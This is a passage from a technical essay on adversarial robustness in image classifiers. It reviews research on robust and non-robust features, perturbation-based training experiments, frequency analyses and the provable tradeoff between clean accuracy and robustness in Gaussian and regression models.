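An attacker limited to directions with a combined share s still achieves √s of the full drop, so directions with small shares can matter more than their shares suggest. Under the ℓ2 attack, x₁ has a share of only 6%, but changing x₁ alone achieves 24% of the drop. But preventing changes to x₁ only reduces the robust error from 8.5% to 7.9%, while preventing changes to x₂ reduces it to 0.7%.

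If A is not diagonal in the chosen basis, direction i contributes wᵢ(Aw)ᵢ, which can be negative. For example, if the weights are (1, 1) and A has diagonal entries 1 and 0.0625 and off-diagonal entries −0.2, the two directions contribute 121% and −21% of the total. The attacker accepts a change in x₂ that raises the score because that change allows a larger one in x₁. Using the eigenvectors of A as the basis avoids negative contributions.

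### Useful and robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if its average product with the label, E[y·f(x)], is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each input. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify clean inputs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

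For a linear feature with weights a, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives the usefulness that remains under attack:

E[y·f(x)] − ε × (dual norm of a) / (standard deviation of a·x).

The standard deviation here is over the whole dataset, so it includes the gap between the classes. The next table applies the formula to the two-feature problem.

| Feature | Usefulness | Under ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | Under ellipsoid attack, A = Σ, ε = 1.457 |
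|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| x₂ | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 2x₁ + 8x₂ | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The feature x₂ is useful but non-robust under any ℓ2 budget above 0.5, yet it is exactly as robust as x₁ under the ellipsoid attack. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation set as well as the data.

Tanner and colleagues use similar measures for linear models but apply them to the true weights θ₀ that generate the labels. They define usefulness as E[y·θ₀ᵀx]/√d, where d is the number of features, and robustness as usefulness minus ε√(θ₀ᵀAθ₀)/√d. Both can also be calculated for a block of features. Unlike the share of damage, which describes a particular trained model, these measures describe the task and the attack.

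They also bound the boundary error using the largest value of √(aᵢ/σᵢ²), which compares how far the attacker can move along a direction with how much the data vary there. The attack can lower any linear classifier's score by at most ε times this maximum, in standard deviations of the score. Under the ℓ2 attack, √(aᵢ/σᵢ²) is 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so x₂ is the more vulnerable feature. A defender can calculate these values before training a model.

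Goh also points out a weakness in the definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose we add to the example a feature x₃ that is pure noise with standard deviation 0.01. The combination x₁ + 50x₃ has a usefulness of 0.87 on clean data, all of it from x₁. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 lowers the usefulness to about −10, and x₃ accounts for more than 99.9% of the drop. The combination therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though its non-robust part contains no information about the label.

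### Training on adversarial perturbations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes an experiment that tested whether the fragile directions in real images contain information about the label. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the researchers chose a target class and added an ℓ2 perturbation of at most 0.5 that made a normally trained network predict that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

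They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, with a budget of 3.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target version is the harder test because the visible content of each image predicts the wrong label, so a network that relied on that content would misclassify the test images. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

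The random-target result is less convincing. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the perturbations can create a slight correlation between robust features and the new labels. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the random-target images, but only 6.81% on the fixed-target images. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so robust features could account for more of the result than Goh's comparison implies.

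Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these images had 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace concluded that wrong labels can pass on what the first network had learned, a form of model distillation.

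This does not explain the fixed-target result. In Wallace's experiment, the unaltered image already contained something that the first network associated with the wrong class. In the fixed-target experiment, the choice of label did not depend on the network's output, so the perturbation must link the image to its new label.

### Perturbations that exploit a single model

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) built perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. At each step, the attack pushes the target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks towards the right one. The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10, using budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2. The last two columns show the results of repeating the fixed-target experiment with each kind of perturbation. "Shifted labels" are the labels that the visible content of the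 training images predicts.

| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, Nakkiran | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, Nakkiran | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the network they target, but a new network trained on the perturbed examples learns nothing useful about the original classes. A network can therefore have both fragile features that other networks share and weaknesses of its own.

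He also showed that a network can be fragile even when a robust classifier exists for the data. The network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With pixel values near −1 and +1, a linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. But a network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

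In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that networks trained on their fixed-target data learn the non-robust features more than the robust ones. Nakkiran's PGD results agree with this for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞, where accuracy was higher on the shifted labels. Which features a network prefers seems to depend on the attack and its budget.

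Later work has kept the distinction between features and bugs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness, whether a model can learn good representations from non-robust features alone, and concludes that they fail it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of model weights.

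### Principal components and frequencies

Principal components are a natural basis for finding low-variance directions, but looking at them one at a time can miss fragile features. Goh used the singular vectors of the data to examine linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. No single vector was both useful and non-robust, but adding up the non-robust ones, each with the sign that matched the label, gave a feature that was both. A defender should therefore measure the combined share of a group of components as well as each component's share.

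Spatial frequencies also form a natural basis for images. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Natural images vary much more at low frequencies, so by the low-variance argument, attacks should use high ones.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial perturbations against a normally trained network were spread evenly over all frequencies. They look high-frequency only in comparison with natural images. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at lower frequencies, as natural images are.

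A perturbation spread evenly across frequencies can also look high-frequency, because there are more high frequencies than low ones. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequency components, and only 81 of them have a frequency of at most 4 in both directions. An evenly spread perturbation therefore has 92% of its squared length outside this low-frequency block, as random noise does on average.

Removing the high frequencies does not make a network robust either. If a linear model's ℓ2 perturbation is spread evenly across frequency components, the 81 low-frequency components account for 8% of the damage. An attacker limited to them still does √0.08 = 28% of the full damage, and can match it with 3.6 times the budget. Similarly, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* found that the normally trained network was not robust at any frequency, except perhaps the very lowest.

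Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) report in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* that clean and adversarial images differ mainly at low frequencies. This is further evidence that attacks are not always high-frequency. It also shows why researchers who publish a spectrum should state which model the attack targeted and whether the figures are totals or averages per component.

Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity to perturbations but also shifts it toward low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises earlier tests in which normally trained networks were sensitive to noise at all but low frequencies, while adversarially trained ones were sensitive to low-frequency noise. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise found that an adversarially trained network gained robustness at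 high frequencies but lost some at low ones. This probably explains why the ℓ∞-robust networks did badly on foggy images, since fog is mostly a low-frequency change.

Another approach is to measure how far an input must move along each direction before the label changes. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) does this for the directions of the discrete cosine transform, a frequency basis similar to the Fourier one. In the two-feature problem, an input at (2, 0.5) reaches the decision boundary after a move of 4 in x₁ or 1 in x₂. For a linear model and an ℓ2 attack, each direction's share of the damage is inversely proportional to the square of this distance, which again gives 94% for x₂. In a neural network, the two measurements can differ because the boundary may curve.

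### Directions with no data

If the data do not vary in some direction, training may leave the model's response to changes in that direction almost arbitrary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies this in a network with one hidden layer, where training changes only the weights into that layer. The inputs are d-dimensional, but all the data lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace.

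The vulnerability arises because gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights only within the data subspace. Each update is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random initial value. With the paper's initialisation and half the hidden units active, the perpendicular part of the score's gradient has a length of about √((d − k)/(2d)), or 0.7 when k is much smaller than d. In that case, a small perturbation of length ε perpendicular to the subspace can lower the score by about 0.7ε. Measuring clean accuracy cannot reveal the problem because clean inputs never leave the subspace. Weight decay would reduce the vulnerability by shrinking all the weights during training.

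*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes a similar argument for curved surfaces. It assumes that the images of each class lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the space of possible images. A classifier can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it. The number of directions that lead away from the manifold grows with d − k, the difference between the dimension of the image space and that of the manifold.

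But adversarial perturbations do not always leave the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which the two classes were concentric 499-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space, and adversarial examples occurred on the spheres. In the two-feature problem, the data fill the whole plane, so no direction leaves the manifold. Off-manifold weaknesses alone also do not easily explain the fixed-target experiment, because a new network trained on perturbations that exploited only those weaknesses would learn nothing that helps it classify clean images.

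*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates the question of which points on the manifold are vulnerable from the question of whether a particular attack can find a path from them to an error. The path may leave the manifold even if the vulnerability comes from how the classes are arranged on it.

### Running the check on a model

For a neural network, we can estimate the shares by adding up the damage at each step of an attack:

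1. Choose a basis, such as the principal components within each class or a set of frequencies, and group the directions into bands.
2. Run a strong attack on the perturbation set of interest. At each step, record the change in the input and the gradient of the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score.
3. For each direction, multiply the change by the average of the gradients before and after the step. Add up these products over the steps and over the directions in each band, then divide by the total.
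4. Compare each band's share with its share of the directions and its share of the data variance.
5. Run the attack again with the most damaging band blocked.

The products should add up to roughly the actual change in the margin. If they don't, the steps are too long for the gradients to approximate that change accurately. The margin is better than the loss here because the loss hardly changes while the network is very confident, so using it would attribute too much of the attack's effect to the later steps.

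The comparison in step 4 guards against results that only reflect how many directions lie inside or outside the subspace. If the data lie near a 50-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional CIFAR-10 space, random noise has on average 98% of its squared length outside that subspace, so the same percentage for an adversarial perturbation is not evidence that the attack targets directions outside it. The shares should be calculated for each image and then averaged, because averaging the perturbations first lets opposite changes cancel out.

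Step 5 must repeat the whole attack because restricting a finished perturbation makes the attacker look weaker than it is, as with the capped ℓ1 attacks. If the new attack succeeds almost as often as the original, protecting that band alone will not help much.

A band can have a large share even if it contains no information about the label, as the noise feature x₃ shows. Testing the perturbations on several newly trained networks helps to reveal whether the band contains such information. If the perturbations fool only the original network, as Nakkiran's did, the attack is probably exploiting an accident of that network's training.

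## Calculating the accuracy cost when the data distribution is known

If we know the data distribution, we don't need to train a model to calculate how much robustness lowers clean accuracy. The two-feature problem is simple enough that we can calculate this exactly.

In class +1, the score w·x is normal with mean wᵀμ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). An attacker with attack matrix A can lower it by up to ε√(wᵀAw), so

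robust error = Φ(−(wᵀμ − ε√(wᵀAw)) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Class −1 has the same error by symmetry, and setting ε = 0 gives the clean error.

### The most robust weights

Let m be the fraction inside the formula, without its minus sign. It counts the standard deviations between the attacked mean score and zero, so the most robust classifier has the largest m. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

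μ = (m/√(wᵀΣw))·Σw + (ε/√(wᵀAw))·Aw.

Multiplying w by a constant doesn't change m, so we can choose its length to make √(wᵀΣw) equal to m. The first coefficient is then 1. Writing λ for the second, we get

w = (Σ + λA)⁻¹μ, where λ√(wᵀAw) = ε.

The second equation determines λ. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the same pair of equations for ℓ2 attacks.

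These are also the weights of the most accurate classifier for noisier data, with covariance Σ + λA instead of Σ. In the example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, λ is about 0.195, which is like adding noise of that variance to both features. This barely affects x₁ but doubles the standard deviation of x₂ from 0.25 to 0.51. The weights change from (2, 8) to about (1.67, 1.94). Clean error rises from 0.23% to 0.66%, and robust error falls from 8.5% to 4.1%.

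The next table repeats the calculation for other ℓ2 budgets.

| ε | λ | w₂/w₁ | Clean error | Robust error | Robust error of 2x₁ + 8x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0.10 | 0.015 | 3.28 | 0.24% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| 0.25 | 0.053 | 2.28 | 0.32% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.195 | 1.16 | 0.66% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| 1.00 | 0.795 | 0.52 | 1.25% | 13.1% | 53.5% |

At an attack budget of 1, the classifier that is most accurate on clean data does worse than guessing, while the most robust classifier loses only one percentage point of clean accuracy and has a robust error of 13.1%. As the budget approaches 2.06, the length of μ, the most robust classifier's weight vector approaches the direction of μ and depends less and less on the covariance of the data. Beyond that budget, the attacker can make the two classes identical.

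A defender can accept a smaller increase in clean error in exchange for less robustness. The best compromises between clean and robust error have the same form with a smaller λ. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.053, clean error is 0.32% and robust error is 5.0%. This achieves four fifths of the possible reduction in robust error, with a fifth of the increase in clean error that the full reduction requires.

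### Why no other classifier does better

The derivation covered only linear classifiers, but *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved that a curved boundary can't do better.

If an input from one class and an input from the other can be perturbed into the same input, no classifier can be robust on both. Suppose we have 100 inputs from each class and can form 20 such pairs without using any input twice. Under attack, every classifier then makes at least 20 errors on the 200 inputs. Finding the largest number of such pairs is an optimal transport problem, in which moving an input of one class onto an input of the other costs 0 if their perturbation sets overlap and 1 if they do not. With equally likely classes, the lowest possible robust error is (1 − C)/2, where C is the minimum average cost.

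For Gaussian classes, the best pairing comes from a constant shift. In the example, let z = λAw = (0.33, 0.38), which has length 0.5. The attacker subtracts z from every input in class +1 and adds it to every input in class −1, which doesn't require knowing which classifier is in use. This produces two Gaussian classes with means ±(1.67, 0.12) and the original covariance. The new means have Mahalanobis length 1.74, so even the best classifier for the shifted data has an error of Φ(−1.74) = 4.1%. The linear classifier with weights (1.67, 1.94) has exactly this robust error, so no classifier has a lower one.

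The same reasoning works for any closed, convex perturbation set that is symmetric about zero and has a nonempty interior. The attacker chooses the shift z in the set that minimizes the Mahalanobis length of μ − z, and the best weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z). For an ℓ∞ attack on data with Σ = I and a mean with no negative entries, Bhagoji and colleagues give the solution zᵢ = min(μᵢ, ε), which also holds for any diagonal Σ. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can remove all the signal in x₂, so the most robust classifier ignores that feature.

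| Perturbation set | ε | Most robust weights | Clean error | Robust error | Robust error of 2x₁ + 8x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | (1.88, 1.88) | 0.76% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | (1.67, 1.94) | 0.66% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | (1.50, 0) | 2.28% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Ellipsoid, A = Σ | 1.457 | (0.97, 3.88) | 0.23% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Kumano shows that an adversarially trained model can find the robust classifier for a new problem from clean examples alone. The model is a linear transformer, meaning a transformer whose attention has no softmax. Given labelled clean inputs from a new two-class Gaussian problem, it classifies an attacked input without changing its parameters. After adversarial training on many such problems, a deep enough model approaches the lowest possible robust error as the number of clean examples grows. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this even with unlimited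 data.

The required depth is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ in whose eigenspaces μ has a nonzero component, which is two in our example. But this is a modest kind of transfer, because the problems share the same μ and Σ up to rotation, so a single λ suits them all. An ℓ2 ball is also unchanged by rotation, unlike most ellipsoids.

### When the attack matches the data

If the attack matrix equals the data covariance, A = Σ, the formula becomes

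robust error = Φ(ε − wᵀμ/√(wᵀΣw)).

The attack moves every linear classifier's mean score toward zero by the same ε standard deviations. The most accurate classifier is therefore also the most robust at every budget, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. The attack still increases error substantially, and at ε = 1.457 the lowest robust error is 8.5%. The transport argument shows that no classifier, linear or not, can do better.

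Bhagoji and colleagues derive this case explicitly, but the shift they give is correct only when μ has Mahalanobis length 1. In general, the shift is εμ/√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).

The accurate weights stay optimal whenever AΣ⁻¹μ points in the same direction as μ, even if A and Σ don't fully match. If A and Σ have the same eigenvectors, with attack eigenvalues aᵢ and data eigenvalues σᵢ², then aᵢ/σᵢ² has to be equal only across the directions where the class means differ. For an ℓ2 attack, the condition holds exactly when μ is an eigenvector of Σ, which is the case where Kumano's transformer needs only one layer.

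The result also depends on the two classes being equally common. Suppose that 90% of inputs belong to class +1 and A = Σ with ε = 1.457. The best direction is still (2, 8), but the best threshold on the score now depends on the budget, because it is better to guess the common class more often when the signal is weaker. The most accurate threshold gives 0.13% clean error and 5.2% robust error, while the most robust threshold gives 0.23% and 4.2%. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues study such tradeoffs in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020). *Robust Linear Regression* notes that their paper highlights the effect of class imbalance.

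### One boundary for every norm

The table of perturbation sets also shows that making a classifier more robust to one set can make it less robust to another. The classifier that is best against the ℓ2 disc has a robust error of 15.4% against the covariance ellipse with ε = 1.457, compared with 8.5% for the accurate classifier. The classifier that is best against the ℓ∞ square uses only x₁ and has a robust error of 6.7% against the disc, where the lowest possible is 4.1%.

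Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that no single boundary is best for all norms, using two classes that do not overlap, each on one of two concentric spheres. The boundary farthest from both classes in ℓ2 distance is the sphere halfway between them. The boundary where every point is equally far from both classes in ℓ∞ distance comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 3,072 dimensions, by their formula, it comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.014 of the inner sphere, compared with 0.15 for the halfway sphere.

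The two boundaries clearly differ, but the example doesn't quite prove the claim. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measure a boundary's robustness by its smallest distance from the data. In the ℓ∞ norm, that distance is 0.15/√3,072, or 0.0027, for both boundaries, and no boundary can do better because the spheres are only twice that far apart at their closest points. By this measure, the halfway sphere is optimal for both norms. The two-feature problem is a better example because the classifier with the lowest ℓ2 robust error differs from the one with the lowest ℓ∞ robust error.

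Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also cite tests on MNIST by Schott and colleagues (2018). A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and none under ℓ0 attacks. Another model kept 80% under ℓ2 attacks and 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. Schott and colleagues describe the first network as overfitted to its norm, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that it did what it was trained to do. The example supports their reply, since the classifiers in the table differ in the same way even though they were not fitted to any data.

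### Regression

In regression, the model predicts a number instead of a class, and the scale of the weights matters as well as their direction. *Robust Linear Regression* assumes that the inputs are normal with covariance Σ and that the label is w₀·x plus noise of variance σ². The clean risk of a model w, its expected squared error, is

E(w) = (w − w₀)ᵀΣ(w − w₀) + σ².

An attacker with budget ε increases the size of every prediction error by ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. The clean prediction error is normal with variance E(w), so its average size is √(2/π)·√E(w). Squaring the increased error and averaging gives the robust risk for any norm:

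E(w) + ε²‖w‖\*² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖w‖\*·√E(w).

Moving w towards w₀ lowers the clean risk, and moving it towards zero lowers the dual norm. To find the best balance, the paper drops the last term, which changes the risk by at most a constant factor. For an ellipsoidal attack, the minimum is then at

w = (Σ + λA)⁻¹Σw₀, with λ = ε².

This resembles the classification formula, but now λ is simply the square of the budget.

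The paper also derives a "free lunch" threshold, beyond which accepting more excess clean risk brings no further robustness, up to constant factors. The threshold is the shrunken model's distance from w₀, √((w − w₀)ᵀΣ(w − w₀)), divided by √(w₀ᵀΣw₀). Its square is the excess clean risk as a share of the risk that the signal would add if the model always predicted zero. For Σ = I and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, λ is 0.25 and the shrunken model is 0.8w₀, so the threshold is 0.2, which corresponds to a normalised excess risk of 4%.

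The constant factors matter at this scale. If w₀ has length 1 and the labels have no noise, w₀ itself minimises the exact robust risk for every budget up to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so robustness to a budget of 0.5 doesn't reduce accuracy. Shrinking to 0.8w₀ would raise the robust risk from 0.25 to 0.33. If the noise variance is 1, the best model at the same budget is about 0.52w₀, with 23% excess risk. The 4% figure therefore indicates how the accuracy loss grows with the budget, but not its actual size.

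The paper's summary table for sparse models has a different problem. It gives the ℓ2 threshold as ε²/(1 + ε²), in the notation used here, which is correct for Σ = I. But the accompanying theorem assumes Σ = I/d, where d is the number of features, and the shrunken model is then w₀/(1 + dε²). The threshold should be

dε²/(1 + dε²).

The paper's first experiment uses d = 400. At that dimension and ε = 0.05, the correct threshold is 0.5, but the printed formula gives 0.0025. The table's formula for λ at a given clean tolerance also lacks a factor of 1/d, although its formulas for the optimal risk include d.

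### Why shrinkage remains when the geometry matches

When A = Σ, the regression solution becomes w₀/(1 + λ). It has the same direction as the solution without an attack, as in classification, but a smaller norm.

Scaling down a classifier's weights doesn't change the labels it predicts. If we halve w, the score, its standard deviation and the attacker's effect on it all halve, but the score's sign stays the same. In regression, halving w also halves the attacker's effect, so a model can always become more robust by making smaller predictions. However, the label keeps its original scale, so these predictions are too small. If we used only the signs of the predictions, the models w₀ and 0.8w₀ would give identical answers and be equally robust.

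When the attack and data don't match, regression can also have a large tradeoff in direction. *Robust Linear Regression* gives an example with Σ = I and an ℓ∞ attack, where the k-th weight of w₀ is 1/k. The squares of these weights have a bounded sum, but their absolute values, which determine the attacker's effect, add up to roughly log d for d features. With 10,000 features, no label noise and a budget of 0.1, the exact robust risk of w₀ is 0.96. Setting every weight after the twentieth to zero lowers it to 0.30 with a normalised excess clean risk of 3%, because those thousands of small weights contribute little to accuracy but account for most of the vulnerability.

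A similar effect occurs under ℓ2 attacks when the variance of the data and the squared weight of w₀ along the kth principal component decline as powers of k. If the squared weights decline faster than 1/k, their sum stays bounded as the dimension grows, and accurate models are also robust to small attacks. If they decline at that rate or more slowly, the sum grows without limit and accurate models become fragile, although robust models with lower accuracy still exist.

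### Beyond Gaussian data

Exact formulas are rare outside such models, but there are bounds for much more general classifiers. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, shows that clean error plus robust error is at least the share of inputs within ε of the decision boundary, and at least the chance that two independent labels for the same input disagree. For squared error, the corresponding bound is one sixth of the larger of the average squared change in output that an attacker can cause and the average squared difference between two such labels.

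For 2x₁ + 8x₂ and the ℓ2 disc of radius 0.5, the first bound is nearly tight, at 8.5% compared with an actual sum of 8.8%. But it applies to only one classifier at a time. To show that a problem has an unavoidable accuracy cost, we would have to prove that every accurate classifier has many inputs near its boundary, which the bound doesn't help us do.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, do prove an unavoidable cost, for the worst distribution in a broad family. Let η(x) be the probability of class +1 at x. The family limits how abruptly η can change in each direction, through an exponent β, and how many inputs have η close to one half, through an exponent α. A smaller β allows rougher changes, and a smaller α allows more ambiguous inputs. When αβ < 1 for the least smooth direction, the lowest robust error exceeds the lowest clean error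 by an amount that grows as

ε^(β(1 + α)/(β + 1)),

even if the distribution is known. When αβ > 1, it grows in proportion to ε. Making η smoother in the other directions doesn't change the rate.

Robustness lowers accuracy because of small islands where the more probable class differs from that of the surroundings. Ignoring an island causes errors inside it, while following its outline leaves the classifier vulnerable at every point within ε of the edge. For islands narrower than about ε^(1/(β + 1)), ignoring them leads to less error under attack.

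This gives an explicit tradeoff curve. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, with a budget of 0.01 and constant factors ignored, a classifier with less than 0.1% excess clean error has about 10% excess robust error. Allowing more clean error steadily lowers the robust error until both excess errors are about 3%, after which allowing more doesn't help. In the paper's simulation with 3,000 samples, the curve is also flat at first, then falls, then flattens again.

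The same caution applies to these figures as to the alternating stripes of Zhang, Xing and colleagues. An attack that moves an input off an island also moves it to a place where the other label is more probable, yet the paper still counts the original label as correct. Some of the unavoidable cost therefore comes from the perturbation set rather than the classifier. The two-feature problem has the same flaw, as noted earlier.

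Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by measuring the distance between the most robust boundary and the most accurate one instead of measuring error. They show that when the model class has no restrictions, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart within any bounded region if the accurate boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε apart if it is smooth. This holds for any norm, with smoothness defined to suit the norm.

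The constant can be large enough to make this guarantee weak at practical budgets. In the two-feature problem, the point on the robust boundary where x₁ = 2 is 0.11, 0.37 and 1.19 away from the accurate boundary for ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. The last distance is more than twice the budget. Distance is also an imperfect guide to error, which depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries.

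Morris and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness conflict in earlier work because the model classes are too simple. They describe the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a conflict among linear classifiers, but the proof for that example covers every classifier. In the Gaussian problem, a linear classifier is already the best possible, so a more flexible model wouldn't help. Their theorem is still consistent with both examples, because it concerns a fixed distribution as the perturbation budget becomes small and allows some accuracy cost at any positive budget.

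### Robustness to most perturbations

Another way to reduce the accuracy loss is to relax the robustness requirement. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) proposes that a model should withstand most perturbations in the set instead of all of them, and reports that this overcomes the tradeoffs of worst-case training. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) also proposes a sliding scale between random and worst-case perturbations.

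We can calculate how much weaker this requirement is for a linear classifier. Suppose the perturbation is uniformly random in an ℓ2 ball and the label must stay the same 95% of the time. In two dimensions, this is equivalent to requiring robustness to a worst-case attack with 81% of the budget, and the robust error of 2x₁ + 8x₂ at ε = 0.5 falls from 8.5% under the full worst-case attack to 4.9%. In 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent budget is only 3% of the original, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image is then equivalent to a worst-case budget of 0.015.

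This standard barely reduces clean accuracy, and it is sensible for sensor noise or other faults that nobody chooses. It offers little protection against an attacker who can compute a gradient, since that person will pick a perturbation from the remaining 5%. *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* (Raman, 2022) also shows that some model classes are learnable in the ordinary sense, but no method that must choose a model from the class can guarantee even this weaker robustness.

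### Are real image classes separated?

All the distributions in this section for which robustness provably lowers clean accuracy have overlapping classes. So does the example of Tsipras and colleagues, since its strong feature is sometimes wrong. If every two inputs from different classes were more than 2ε apart, robustness would not require any loss of accuracy. A classifier could assign each input to the class with the nearest member. A perturbation of length at most ε would leave the input within ε of its own class and more than ε from any other, so the classifier's answer would never change.

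Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues make this argument about photographs in *A closer look at accuracy vs. robustness* (2020). According to *Robust Linear Regression*, they observed that natural images are well separated and concluded that a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy if its output changes slowly near each image.

Bhagoji and colleagues found similar separation when they computed their transport bound on real images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST (the digits 3 and 7) and did the same for the corresponding classes in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Under ℓ∞, the classes were too well separated for the bound to be of much interest. Under ℓ2, the robustly trained networks had higher errors than the bound required, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at ℓ2 budgets of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8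 on MNIST. Current classifiers are therefore far from the limit that overlap imposes on these images.

But separation between sampled images doesn't establish that their classes are separated, because random samples in high dimensions are far apart whether or not the classes overlap. For example, if two classes have the same distribution, in which each of 3,072 pixels varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, no classifier can do better than chance. Yet any two sampled images are about 7.8 apart in ℓ2 distance, so 2,000 images from each class would appear perfectly separated in a test with a budget of 0.5.

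Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiments give a more direct reason for doubt. The label changes they found show that some possible images of different digits are closer together than the sampled ones. The unavoidable loss of accuracy, if there is any, depends on how often such in-between images occur naturally, which the experiments did not measure.

A result by Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024), described by Bahmani, gives firmer support for Yang and colleagues' conclusion when data have low-dimensional structure. It assumes that a few hidden variables generate the data through a matrix W, followed by a monotone function applied to each coordinate. Under an ℓp attack, the boundary error of the most accurate classifier vanishes as the number of pixels d grows, provided that the smallest singular value of W grows faster than ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). For p ≥ 2, that quantity is the largest ℓ2 length the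 perturbation can have, so each hidden variable must affect the image much more than the attacker can. Photographs may well meet this condition at the usual perturbation budgets, since changing the subject alters far more of the picture than 3% noise does.

I think the separation argument is probably right for most clear photographs at these budgets. If so, most of the 7.6-point gap in clean accuracy that *VanillaBench* measured on CIFAR-10 comes from limited data and imperfect training, not from the distribution of images. The argument does not apply to credit or medical records, where people with nearly identical data often have different outcomes.

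## Choosing which directions to defend in training

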